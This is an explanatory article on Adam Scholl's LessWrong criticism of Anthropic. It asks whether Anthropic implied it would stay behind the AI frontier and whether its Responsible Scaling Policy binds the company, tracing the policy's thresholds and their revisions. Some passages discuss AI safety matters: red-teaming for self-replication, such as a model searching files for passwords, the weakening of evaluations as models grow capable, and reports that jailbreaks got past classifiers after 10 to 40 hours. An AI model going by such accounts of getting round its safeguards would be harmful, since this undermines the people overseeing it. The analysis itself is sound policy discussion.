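# Adam Scholl's criticism of Anthropic over the AI frontier and its safety commitments

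## Who Adam Scholl is and what the dispute is about

Adam Scholl is a writer on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have debated the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2009. He is a critic of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of building AI safely. Scholl argues that Anthropic let people believe it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then did so. He also argues that the company is barely constrained by its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic's leaders answer that a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it, and that their record supports this.

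### Scholl's background and views on alignment

Scholl used to work at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR lists him among its former staff as "Instructor & Special Projects" and says he previously worked in politics, journalism and startups. He and other staff took questions from the public in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. CFAR (2019) reported that since 2018 it had spent about a third of its staff time on AI risk workshops for computer scientists, which it ran with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups.

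An early form of Scholl's later criticism appears in *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post from July 2022. It proposed a word for the AI counterpart of greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. His example of greenwashing was Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California, which by his account costs the oil company little to maintain and many millions to advertise. He expected that as money and attention flowed into AI safety, more people would gain by making their projects look better for safety than they are. In the discussion under the post, he worried, without naming Anthropic, that people conclude that work on capabilities (making models able to do more) must somehow help with safety because an organisation's leaders talk about safety, even if the organisation spends little on it and is trying to advance the state of the art.

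Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In a forum comment collected in *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl put at about 15% the chance that alignment is easy enough for "prosaic techniques" even to be able to suffice. These techniques extend the ways companies already train and test models, with no new theory behind them. Because developers might not use them well enough, the chance that they will succeed is at most about 15%. The estimate does not cover other ways AI could turn out well, such as a theoretical breakthrough or a halt to development.

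Scholl did not explain how he arrived at the 15% figure for alignment. He gave it in passing, in a comment on whether training models for lethal uses adds to the danger, and he often puts rough numbers on hunches. In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he once estimated that building social ties was 90% of the reason for CFAR's alumni reunions and 15% of the reason for its AI-risk workshops. The alignment figure deserves about the same weight as those estimates. It reflects how pessimistic he is, but it is not evidence that he is right.

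Scholl has given his reasons piecemeal. He once studied how neurons encode information and found it no help in predicting a person he knew well, so he doubts that studying the machinery of neural networks will show whether a powerful system is working against its makers. He struggles to imagine AI systems successfully doing alignment research for us, "mostly because of Godzilla-ish concerns", meaning the fear of releasing one monster to deal with another. He also questions how much quick experiments on today's models can teach. Darwin, Carnot and Shannon, he wrote, would hardly have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from present-day systems. Lucas Teixeira, a researcher who had argued for such experiments, replied that Carnot and Shannon very probably did benefit from the industry of their day. Their disagreement bears on the dispute with Anthropic because much of the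 company's case for building strong models is that one learns how to make them safe by working on them.

Scholl also compares AI with aviation. Engineers can say with some confidence how often an aircraft will fail, whereas AI risk estimates amount, in his parody, to "I don't know man, probably some double digit chance of extinction." He thinks the AI field lacks the skill to estimate risk this well but could learn it. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, replied that developers could probably make a case for a risk of around 1–5%, even with very powerful systems that nobody understands internally, by monitoring and restricting them and running many experiments on how misalignment arises. But Greenblatt called that level of risk horrifying too. They disagree about how much present methods can achieve, though neither thinks the present situation is acceptable.

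The criticism of Anthropic does not depend on the 15%. In his 2024 post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Scholl wrote that even if alignment proves easy, survival may still depend on getting the absolute basics right, and that people are mostly failing at those. His example was that AI companies pay the staff who judge whether a model is safe partly in company shares.

### LessWrong and Anthropic

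Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger of superhuman AI for years, founded LessWrong in early 2009 as a community blog about thinking more clearly. Its community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and act on it. Many people in both communities came to see AI as the greatest threat of the century, and Anthropic drew early staff, money and goodwill from these communities. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All three also gave money to AI safety causes.

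So opinion on LessWrong matters more than the forum's size would suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a reputation for responsibility as one of the company's main recruiting tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because they knew Anthropic for some responsible practice. If the people who care most about such practices decide that the reputation is undeserved, Anthropic loses a recruiting tool it needs. Several of its employees still argue with critics on the forum under their own names.

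Scholl also focuses on Anthropic's reputation because he thinks it may affect regulation. He thinks governments should treat AI companies more like private citizens building weapons of mass destruction, but may regulate them like technology startups, and are more likely to do so the more "responsible" the companies seem. He therefore argues that it helps to spread information about how hard the companies are actually trying. Nathan Helm-Burger, another LessWrong commenter, thought it makes sense to ask whether Anthropic is careful enough only once the pressure to race from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers has gone.

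### Ahead of the frontier or behind it

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Pushing it means building or releasing a model more capable than any rival's. A company learns from building such a model even if it doesn't release it, and the model may speed up the company's research. Releasing the model shows every competitor what is possible and takes customers from them.

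Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to want even a safety-minded company to stay behind the frontier. Safety research takes time, and each new leading model tends to shorten the time available, because rivals spend more and check less to catch up, whatever the leader's intentions. Some people go further and think nobody should be building such models yet, so a talented person does more good by working for a treaty or a law than by joining any of the companies.

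The opposing argument is that other companies will carry on regardless, so a company that drops out loses its influence and its access to the strongest models, whose safety most needs study. Amodei calls his version of this the "Race to the Top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits a "real tension" here, since being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He also admits in a footnote that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, to whether the extra influence a company gains by leading, rather than following closely, is worth the extra speed.

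The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is the RSP itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and they trace parts of Californian, New York and European law to the RSP. But when Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, Claude was behind OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model available. The example therefore supports being near the frontier, but it is little evidence on whether a company has to be ahead.

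Another argument, which Knight Lee put to Scholl on LessWrong, compares spending on AI safety and capabilities. Lee estimated the world's spending at $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on capabilities. A company that added $0.1 billion to each would double safety spending and raise capabilities spending by 0.05%, so Lee argued that even a company that splits its effort evenly should help safety far more than it hastens the danger. But the organisations that worried Scholl in 2022 put only a small fraction of their resources into safety. The argument also leaves out what rivals spend in response to a stronger competitor. And anyone who shares Scholl's pessimism about prosaic methods would expect doubling the work on them to produce much less than a doubling of safety.

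Anthropic's influence on law is harder to judge. The company supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires leading developers to publish their safety frameworks. Its record on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, is more contested. Joseph Miller, commenting on LessWrong, accused the company of lobbying against letting the state enforce liability before any harm occurred. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, pointed out that he and many colleagues had publicly supported the bill. In a 2025 exchange with Scholl, Hatfield-Dodds favoured laws on liability and general frameworks, and tended to oppose laws that fix particular tests while the science is still developing. Scholl found it hard to reconcile this worry about locking in rules too early with Anthropic's attempt to automate AI research as soon as it could.

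### The Responsible Scaling Policy in outline

Anthropic first published the RSP in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) dates the second main version to October 2024 and the third to February 2026, with smaller revisions in between and since. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or causing mass destruction by acting on its own.

The original design borrowed from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. An AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a degree of danger with a set of safeguards:

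- ASL-1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess.
- ASL-2 covers systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful in practice, for instance because the instructions they give are unreliable or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic placed its own models here in 2023.
- ASL-3 covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show a low level of ability to act autonomously.

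Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined at first, as too far from the systems of the day.

Staff run evaluations to find out where a model belongs, testing whether it has a dangerous ability or one thought to come before it. This includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. Staff then compare the results with a threshold, the point at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous exchanges), limits on who may use the model without classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around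 the defences, and security against theft. A model crosses another threshold, for AI that does AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

An official within the company, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees compliance. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can revise it.

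### The two positions

Scholl objects to the word "responsible". He allows that a company might be unable to reduce the risk of disaster by much, and that the best it can do might be a kind of triage, though he doubts that this is the true situation. He says a company in that position has to announce it loudly, or others will conclude that it has the risk under control. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who had defended calling such a company "reasonable", agreed with him on this and expected AI companies to keep misleading people about the absolute level of risk. Scholl thinks the RSP makes the problem worse. He wrote that its language is so vague that "it barely constrains their response at all", and that both detecting danger and reacting to it come down to "wildly subjective judgment calls". He also doesn't take the leadership's good faith for granted. When Raemon, a LessWrong moderator,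 suggested that Amodei worries about misuse and simply doesn't believe alignment is that hard, Scholl agreed about misuse but answered that a person with real arguments that alignment isn't that hard would probably have produced them by now.

Amodei argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He believes safe AI is possible and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers stopping now neither feasible nor desirable, given the benefits of AI and the prospect of authoritarian states building it first, although by November 2026 he was calling for the whole field to slow down. On the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. To defend the company's good faith, Amodei answered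 another critic, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in October 2026 with a list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including its support for SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints the reply and accepts that the losses were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left the company little choice.

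Much of the dispute depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody can settle by looking at one company. Evidence can help answer three narrower questions. Before it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, did Anthropic give people good reason to think it would not push the frontier? Does the Responsible Scaling Policy bind Anthropic when following it would hurt the company? Can Anthropic's employees be trusted to judge how dangerous a model is when the company wants to sell it?

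## Did Anthropic signal that it would not push the frontier?

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that its largest version, Opus, beat its peers on most of the usual tests. In the announcement, Anthropic also hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society. Several people on LessWrong were surprised, because they had understood that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind the frontier. Most of the evidence about the alleged promise came out in the argument that followed, which included Scholl's complaint about the frontier.

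The fullest statement of the charge came from a commenter, probably the LessWrong user aysja, who later wrote that they had cited Amodei's remarks because they were public. The commenter conceded that, to their knowledge, Anthropic had never publicly said it would not push the frontier, and that the belief rested on word of mouth and "some vague statements from Dario". But they thought Anthropic had strongly implied it and must have known that people believed it. In their view, Anthropic let the belief stand, perhaps because engineers who worry about safety would rather work for a company that isn't racing.

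### What people heard

Dustin Moskovitz's testimony carries weight because he invested his own money in Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model that followed Claude 3, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's own statement was later taken down, but at least one LessWrong user reports having read it before then. A commenter asked whether his conversation with Amodei took place before or after Anthropic published the RSP. The timing matters because adopting a written policy could have ended an assurance made in 2022, but not one made in 2024.

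Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for his early writing on how AI improves with scale, then disclosed that he had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily and train models at or beyond the frontier to do safety research on them, but would sell access only to "second-best models". He understood that it would wait for someone else to raise the standard and then catch up, so that it could stay relevant without adding to the race.

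Gwern added that the releases of Claude 1 and Claude 2 had matched this policy, since Claude 2 was still much weaker than GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because a company that couldn't build anything better than GPT-4 would have left the same record. The first Claude is better evidence. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer the model to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Knight Lee, replying to Scholl, called this no small sacrifice, since an earlier release might have made Anthropic bigger than OpenAI. So Anthropic held back when it could have gone first and told the public that its distance from other models was a factor, but it didn't say that it would decide the same way next time.

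Amodei's public remarks were looser. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build models "way bigger" than other organisations' or stir up hype about them. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", which rules out a large lead but not a small one. One defender of the company thought these remarks were compatible with the release of Claude 3, and that Amodei's comments to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, were fully consistent with matching GPT-4 long after its release. The defender argued that if these were the most damning quotations critics could find, the community had been engaging in wishful thinking.

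That reply is weaker because the quotations weren't the main evidence, as aysja explained in answer to a similar objection. aysja said the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier came mostly from people who worked there and agreed that this was the implication, but that it seemed bad form to name them. Another commenter had heard people at or close to the company say things like "We won't advance the state of the art", but hadn't asked for specifics. One of Anthropic's critics has since reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, came away with the same understanding as Moskovitz. All of this is hearsay, some of it from unnamed people, but it comes from investors, employees and an outside writer, so it is hard to attribute to one listener's mistake.

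### What investors heard

The evidence on the other side comes from a pitch deck that leaked in 2023, when Anthropic was raising money. It contained the prediction that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The commenter who opened the attack took the plain meaning to be that Anthropic was racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). Others in the thread turned the deck into a charge of deception, which runs as follows:

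1. Anthropic told investors that it hoped for a lead nobody could close.
2. Amodei told Moskovitz and others that Anthropic was committed to avoiding any meaningful lead.
3. Nobody can sincerely hold both plans.
4. So Anthropic misled either its investors or its supporters.

One commenter called this "straightforward deception" and a horribly unethical thing to lie about. They wrote that if Anthropic never planned to get meaningfully ahead, promising investors an uncatchable lead was "maybe even beyond the bar for criminal fraud, though I'm not sure". Nobody in the thread offered a legal argument for the fraud claim.

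Gwern disputed the third premise, arguing that a company can be out of reach without releasing its best model. He imagined a market led by Anthropic and one other firm, in which a newcomer would have to spend $10 billion to train a competing model. The leaders could then bankrupt the newcomer by cutting their prices or releasing improvements they had held back, and knowing this, nobody would try. He compared this to Intel and AMD, which for years kept rivals out of the market for computer processors. Anthropic could then remain permanently in second place and still be too far ahead for anyone else to catch. Another commenter said that "anyone" in the deck would then mean new entrants such as the French company Mistral, not OpenAI.

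This shows that the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but it is less convincing as an account of what investors understood. The critic replied that it would be strange to read "anyone" so narrowly in a document that asks for a billion dollars, and that investors would be unlikely to pay so much for a pledge never to sell a substantially better product than the main competitor. The response, alluding to OpenAI, was that a startup had raised tens of billions while telling investors to think of their money as being "in the spirit of a donation". So investors do accept odd terms, but OpenAI put its terms in writing. The defence works only if Anthropic's investors knew about a limit on releases that the quoted line doesn't hint at.

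The argument assumes that both statements describe the company's plans at the same time, but Gwern's conversation took place before ChatGPT and the deck leaked after it. Neither side made much of this gap. One commenter thought that until about mid-2022 Anthropic had really intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it, and that it changed course between late 2022 and early 2023, when competition intensified. If so, Amodei could have been sincere with both audiences, but he would then have owed Moskovitz and the others a correction.

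Another defence came from a commenter who accepted that there was some deception but played down its importance. The commenter argued that startups routinely oversell themselves to investors, and that money that went to Anthropic might otherwise have gone to companies that care less about safety. When challenged, the commenter agreed that most of the money wouldn't have gone to OpenAI, but still thought it good if Anthropic had drawn funds and computing power away from Google and Meta. This defence concedes too much, because if the deck was sales talk, Anthropic did mislead its investors, and the only remaining question is how much that matters.

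It is also uncertain how much Anthropic gained from its reputation for restraint. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in the first round, believes the founders would have raised as much without investors like him. He finds it plausible but unclear that safety-minded backers helped with early recruiting. The reputation did bring in some help, as one participant in the thread had been sharing research ideas with Anthropic and, when asked about it, said they would probably pause for a while.

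### How far ahead Claude 3 was

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argued that Claude 3 didn't advance the frontier. If so, Anthropic had not yet broken even the promise that Moskovitz thought he had heard. Anthropic's table compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but OpenAI had since released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo. Wherever Opus and GPT-4 Turbo both had a score, GPT-4 Turbo's was higher. Anthropic had acknowledged the newer model's higher scores in a footnote. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Opus solved 84.9%, about 18 points more than the original GPT-4, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.8%. MSPoweruser's *Is Claude 3 really better than GPT-4?* (2024) also reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics and in reasoning over text. A commenter who tested the models on 267 puzzles from Connections, a *New York Times* word game, scored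 GPT-4 Turbo at 31.0 and Opus at 27.3.

Chan concluded that matching what OpenAI had released a year earlier was compatible with staying behind the frontier. He also agreed that Anthropic had benefited from the impression among effective altruists that it would stay behind. After using Claude 3 for a full day, he found that it had noticeable advantages in coding and mathematical reasoning that the tests missed, and he now thought it was advancing the frontier "at least a little". The makers of Aider, a tool for programming with AI, found that Opus beat all of OpenAI's models on their own test of 133 coding exercises.

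So the answer in March 2024 depended on what "meaningfully" meant. The opening critic thought Anthropic had either exaggerated in its announcement or pushed the frontier after implying that it wouldn't. The footnote weakens the accusation of exaggeration, and a small lead in some tasks may not count as meaningful. But even a small lead can intensify a race. One commenter, who expected to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, imagined a manager at OpenAI telling staff to move a bit faster with the top models before too many other customers did the same.

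Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, made this defence much harder to maintain. Mowshowitz, in *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), had no doubt that it advanced what the public could use. A commenter on LessWrong could still imagine people at Anthropic believing that they were keeping to their earlier position, "especially with a sprinkle of motivated reasoning", since each release was a small improvement rather than a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But under that reading, a company could lead the field indefinitely without ever meaningfully advancing it, which probably did not reassure Moskovitz.

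### What Anthropic's staff have answered

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety work, replied in the thread on Claude 3. He wrote that he had tried to understand Anthropic's strategy before he joined and never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. As he understood it, the company would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He added that the RSP had since made the strategy more explicit: Anthropic would build and release whatever it could within the policy's limits.

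Hubinger's first-hand testimony counts against the idea that everyone around Anthropic heard the same promise, but it can't show what Amodei said to Moskovitz. Hubinger also summarizes the old strategy as careful timing of releases, and a hopeful listener might have taken something like that as a rule.

A critic in the thread replied to his point about the RSP that the policy's language fits both a company that pushes the frontier and one that doesn't. People who already believed in the promise had read the policy as a plan for scaling responsibly to whatever extent Anthropic scaled at all. If the RSP replaced an earlier position, the critic thought Anthropic should have said so and explained why. The RSP is also quite different from the rule Gwern described, under which Anthropic may follow a rival's release. Under the RSP of that time, the company had to ignore rivals' releases when judging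 whether a model was too dangerous, so that nobody could justify a risky model by pointing to someone else's. This removed one excuse for releasing a model, but it gave no reason to hold back a safe model merely because it was the best.

The closest thing to a direct answer from Anthropic is a second-hand report from a commenter under *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, who asked the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said no and added that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. If the report is accurate, Anthropic doesn't accept Chan's defence of it.

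Mowshowitz looked into the matter after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Anthropic's employees gave consistent accounts. They were sorry about the impression people had, but said the company had never promised anything. They said it had told people it would consider its effect on the frontier, and had held back the first Claude for that reason. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had made clear it would try to avoid advancing the frontier and saw doing so as a drawback, but had made no hard promise. He knew of no hard commitment it had broken, but he thought it had shown itself willing to give people an impression of its intentions and then act otherwise.

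That is probably the fairest reading of the public evidence. But if advancing the frontier had a downside, Anthropic must at some point have decided that the benefits outweighed it, and that decision still needs explaining. As far as aysja knew, nobody had said what safety concern, if any, motivated the change. Much of the research Anthropic describes, such as automated red-teaming or ways of controlling a model that can't be trusted, doesn't obviously require the best model in the world, and aysja asked why a company slightly behind couldn't do it. The Claude 3 announcement presented the hypothesis about influence without mentioning that the company had ever thought differently.

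### Six explanations

In 2025 a LessWrong commenter, apparently Raemon, described raising Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social gathering. They agreed that it was odd, said that restraint had perhaps been a de facto priority a couple of years earlier but never an explicit policy, and the conversation moved on. The commenter regretted letting it go, and listed the explanations that the employees ought to be considering:

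- Moskovitz and Gwern took Amodei's words as more of a commitment than he meant, and a reasonable bystander would blame them for it.
- Amodei explained himself badly, in a way that was understandable but likely to leave many people confused.
- He changed his mind, so that Anthropic broke something like a commitment, and later denials are something like lies.
- He deliberately used open-ended words to reassure an important backer without binding himself.
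- He lied to both men.
- He was deceiving or confusing himself.

Notes or messages from 2022 would be the best evidence for distinguishing these explanations. If they show Amodei talking about what Anthropic would try to do, his listeners probably read too much into what he said. A written rule on releases from that year, followed by a document dropping it, would point to a change of mind. Plans from October 2022 to release the best model as soon as possible would point to a lie. Clumsiness and calculated vagueness are harder to tell apart, because the words could be identical. It would help to know whether Amodei spoke more plainly to other audiences in the same months, and whether anyone told him that Moskovitz had misunderstood. Self-deception might leave no evidence except a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable to him at the time.

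Public evidence narrows the list somewhat. An outright lie in 2022 fits poorly with Anthropic's decision at the time to hold back a model it could have released. The listeners may have read too much into what they heard, but Gwern follows the field closely and described a fairly detailed policy, and Moskovitz had every reason to listen carefully. (Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had, which may have coloured his memory.) A change of mind after ChatGPT fits the dates best. But the employees say that restraint was only ever one consideration among others. If that is true, there was no firm policy to abandon, and the most likely explanation is loose talk, innocent or otherwise. The commenter thought that even innocent confusion was serious in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and a reason to be more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances.

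Anthropic now clearly pushes the frontier. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026, and Anthropic was leading the field when it delayed training its next model that month. People still disagree about what Amodei promised in conversations in 2022, and his own account of them would help resolve this more than another ranking would.

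## Does the Responsible Scaling Policy bind Anthropic?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a LessWrong writer who was pressing AI companies to improve their safety practices, posted a list called *Asks for Anthropic*, which included a request that the company encourage its staff to talk about risk with outsiders. Hatfield-Dodds, who already did, replied that most colleagues probably held back because it was exhausting. He said they had to keep confidences, and that a loud minority made the AI safety community the most hostile place he spent time in. Scholl guessed that another reason was that Anthropic's plan made little sense and was therefore hard to defend. He wrote that the company was trying to build a mind vastly smarter than any human and relied on "periodic vibe checks to see whether their staff feel sketched out yet" to make sure this went well.

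The sentence annoyed even people who partly agreed with it. Raemon thought it was an unfair summary of Anthropic, though partly true. Joseph Miller called it an obvious straw man that made a basically correct point easy to dismiss. Scholl granted that squeezing the whole RSP into one sentence had probably been rude, or a mistake, but still argued that the sentence was fair.

### The argument behind the "vibe check"

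Anthropic looks for dangerous abilities mostly by red-teaming. Nobody understands these models well enough to check directly whether one could, for example, copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. So red-teamers test for something easier to observe that probably has to come first. Scholl's example was searching a computer's files for passwords. In his view, such a test mostly measures how sketchy the model seems to the evaluators, who then have to guess what the result means for the dangerous ability.

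Scholl thought the policy's wording also left the response open, so people at Anthropic would be judging by general impression at both stages. He accepted that this process is more elaborate than what people usually call a vibe check, but expected its conclusions to be about as sound.

Scholl's point about indirect tests matters less while models are weak. If a model needs to find passwords to replicate itself, an easy test showing that it can't find them is enough to rule out replication. Once a model can find passwords, the test gives little evidence about whether it can replicate, so the tests become less useful as models become more dangerous.

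Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of that version, writes that the company switched on its ASL-3 protections that May because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such a trial is much more rigorous than an intuitive judgement, but the company still had to decide without knowing how dangerous the model was.

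A commenter called Tsvi, who denied that Scholl's phrase was a straw man, compared Anthropic to people piling up hot uranium beside a city. These people have detectors, documents and trusted leaders, but can't explain what a safe pile would look like. Stein-Perlman answered that if Anthropic doesn't build powerful AI, someone less careful will. That may be a good reason to build it, but it doesn't explain what a safe version would look like.

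Scholl also cited Amodei's remark to the podcaster Logan Bartlett that a responsible scaling plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl inferred that Amodei liked such policies partly because they constrain so little. But the remark would also describe a good policy, which wouldn't delay harmless models. It matters more whether Anthropic has specified in advance what makes slowing down necessary, and who can decide otherwise. Anthropic has changed the policy considerably on both points.

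### One test result under three versions

Suppose a model passes half the tasks in a test of autonomy, meaning the abilities it would need to spread and survive without human help.

The September 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if a model scored at least half on the evaluation. Anthropic itself would then decide whether the model was dangerous or the evaluation had been "overly conservative". If it decided the model was dangerous, it would need stronger safeguards before continuing.

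Anthropic seems to have used this freedom. According to Stein-Perlman, it quietly made the autonomy threshold for ASL-3 substantially higher and decided that the old one was only a "yellow line", without officially updating the policy. He asked for an explanation, though he admitted that he hadn't tried hard to find out what happened.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the autonomy threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Passing half of the old tasks no longer had a fixed consequence, and reaching the checkpoint didn't require a pause. Instead, Anthropic would test the model for the ability to automate AI research, specify the safeguards for that ability in more detail and publish an update on its security. The threshold that required stronger safeguards was much higher.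 A model had to be able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

The 2024 text was strict in other respects. Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. The company would not train another model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. If it couldn't find an adequate stopgap, it would withdraw a model from use or even delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

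But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" on whether the case for a model was good enough. They could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the full safeguards, and the policy set no deadline for replacing these. Either of them could also decide what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, but this step did not require approval from the board or the Trust. Nobody outside the company could overrule a finding that a model was below the threshold, although the arrangement can be read as only an extra veto, since staff first had to make a case for that finding.

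Under version 3, published in February 2026, the same test result, passing half of the tasks, would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. It would be evidence for a Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes how dangerous its models are, including those it uses only internally, and weighs benefits against risks. The same two officials then decide on deployment, and a commenter under Karnofsky's post noticed that the policy doesn't oblige them to follow the report's conclusion. If they go ahead with a high-risk model, Anthropic has to record how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy still has thresholds, but the more ambitious safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry.

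### What the policy made Anthropic do

Hubinger has long defended policies like the RSP as conditional pauses, in which a company stops until it meets a standard. When critics complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, he answered that the text stated the conditions. He was right about the first two versions, since inadequate security alone could have halted training. In 2025 he also corrected someone who doubted that the ASL-4 thresholds existed. He wrote that Anthropic had specified them for weapons and for AI research, and had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it.

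The ASL-3 protections are better evidence that the policy had some force. Anthropic accepted the burden of stronger safeguards even though it hadn't shown that its model was dangerous and had only been unable to rule it out. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the RSP, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The work depended on many departments with other priorities, and on dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. He says researchers developed the main filters largely because of pressure from the policy.

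People disagree about how well the filters work. One commenter thought anyone could get past them with about ten hours of effort, but their example involved a chemical weapon, which the strengthened protections didn't cover. Someone who had worked on that example replied that a method for biological weapons took more like 40 hours, and that the vulnerability had since been fixed. Karnofsky himself isn't sure the filters were worth all the effort put into them. Still, the policy led Anthropic to annoy paying customers, so it does more than "barely" constrain the company.

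Anthropic's defenders also have a reasonable case for loose wording. When Stein-Perlman asked for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and outside audits, Hatfield-Dodds replied that research on safety cases was less than a year old and that AI safety had no auditors or audit standards yet. Precise rules can also misdirect effort. Karnofsky worries that the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to focus on protecting model weights and neglect duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

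However, Anthropic could make all these improvements while continuing to build stronger models. Scholl's doubts matter most where the policy would have required it to stop.

### Version 3 and the promise to pause

Karnofsky helped invent responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In February 2025 he began to push for a new version of Anthropic's policy. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

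Karnofsky writes that by 2025 the next levels of the policy were doing more harm than good. People generally understood them to require Anthropic to protect its models from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that level of security in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or otherwise slowing the company just as much.

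He doesn't think Anthropic should pause alone. Some companies close behind it would treat a pause as an opportunity. Tests may also leave it unclear for a long time whether a model is dangerous, so he expects that Anthropic would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a lone pause could be right one day, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance.

Karnofsky also thinks the promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Version 3 does this by removing the promised consequence of crossing a threshold. Anthropic instead publishes a Roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but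 achievable, and relies on embarrassment and performance reviews to get them done. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record.

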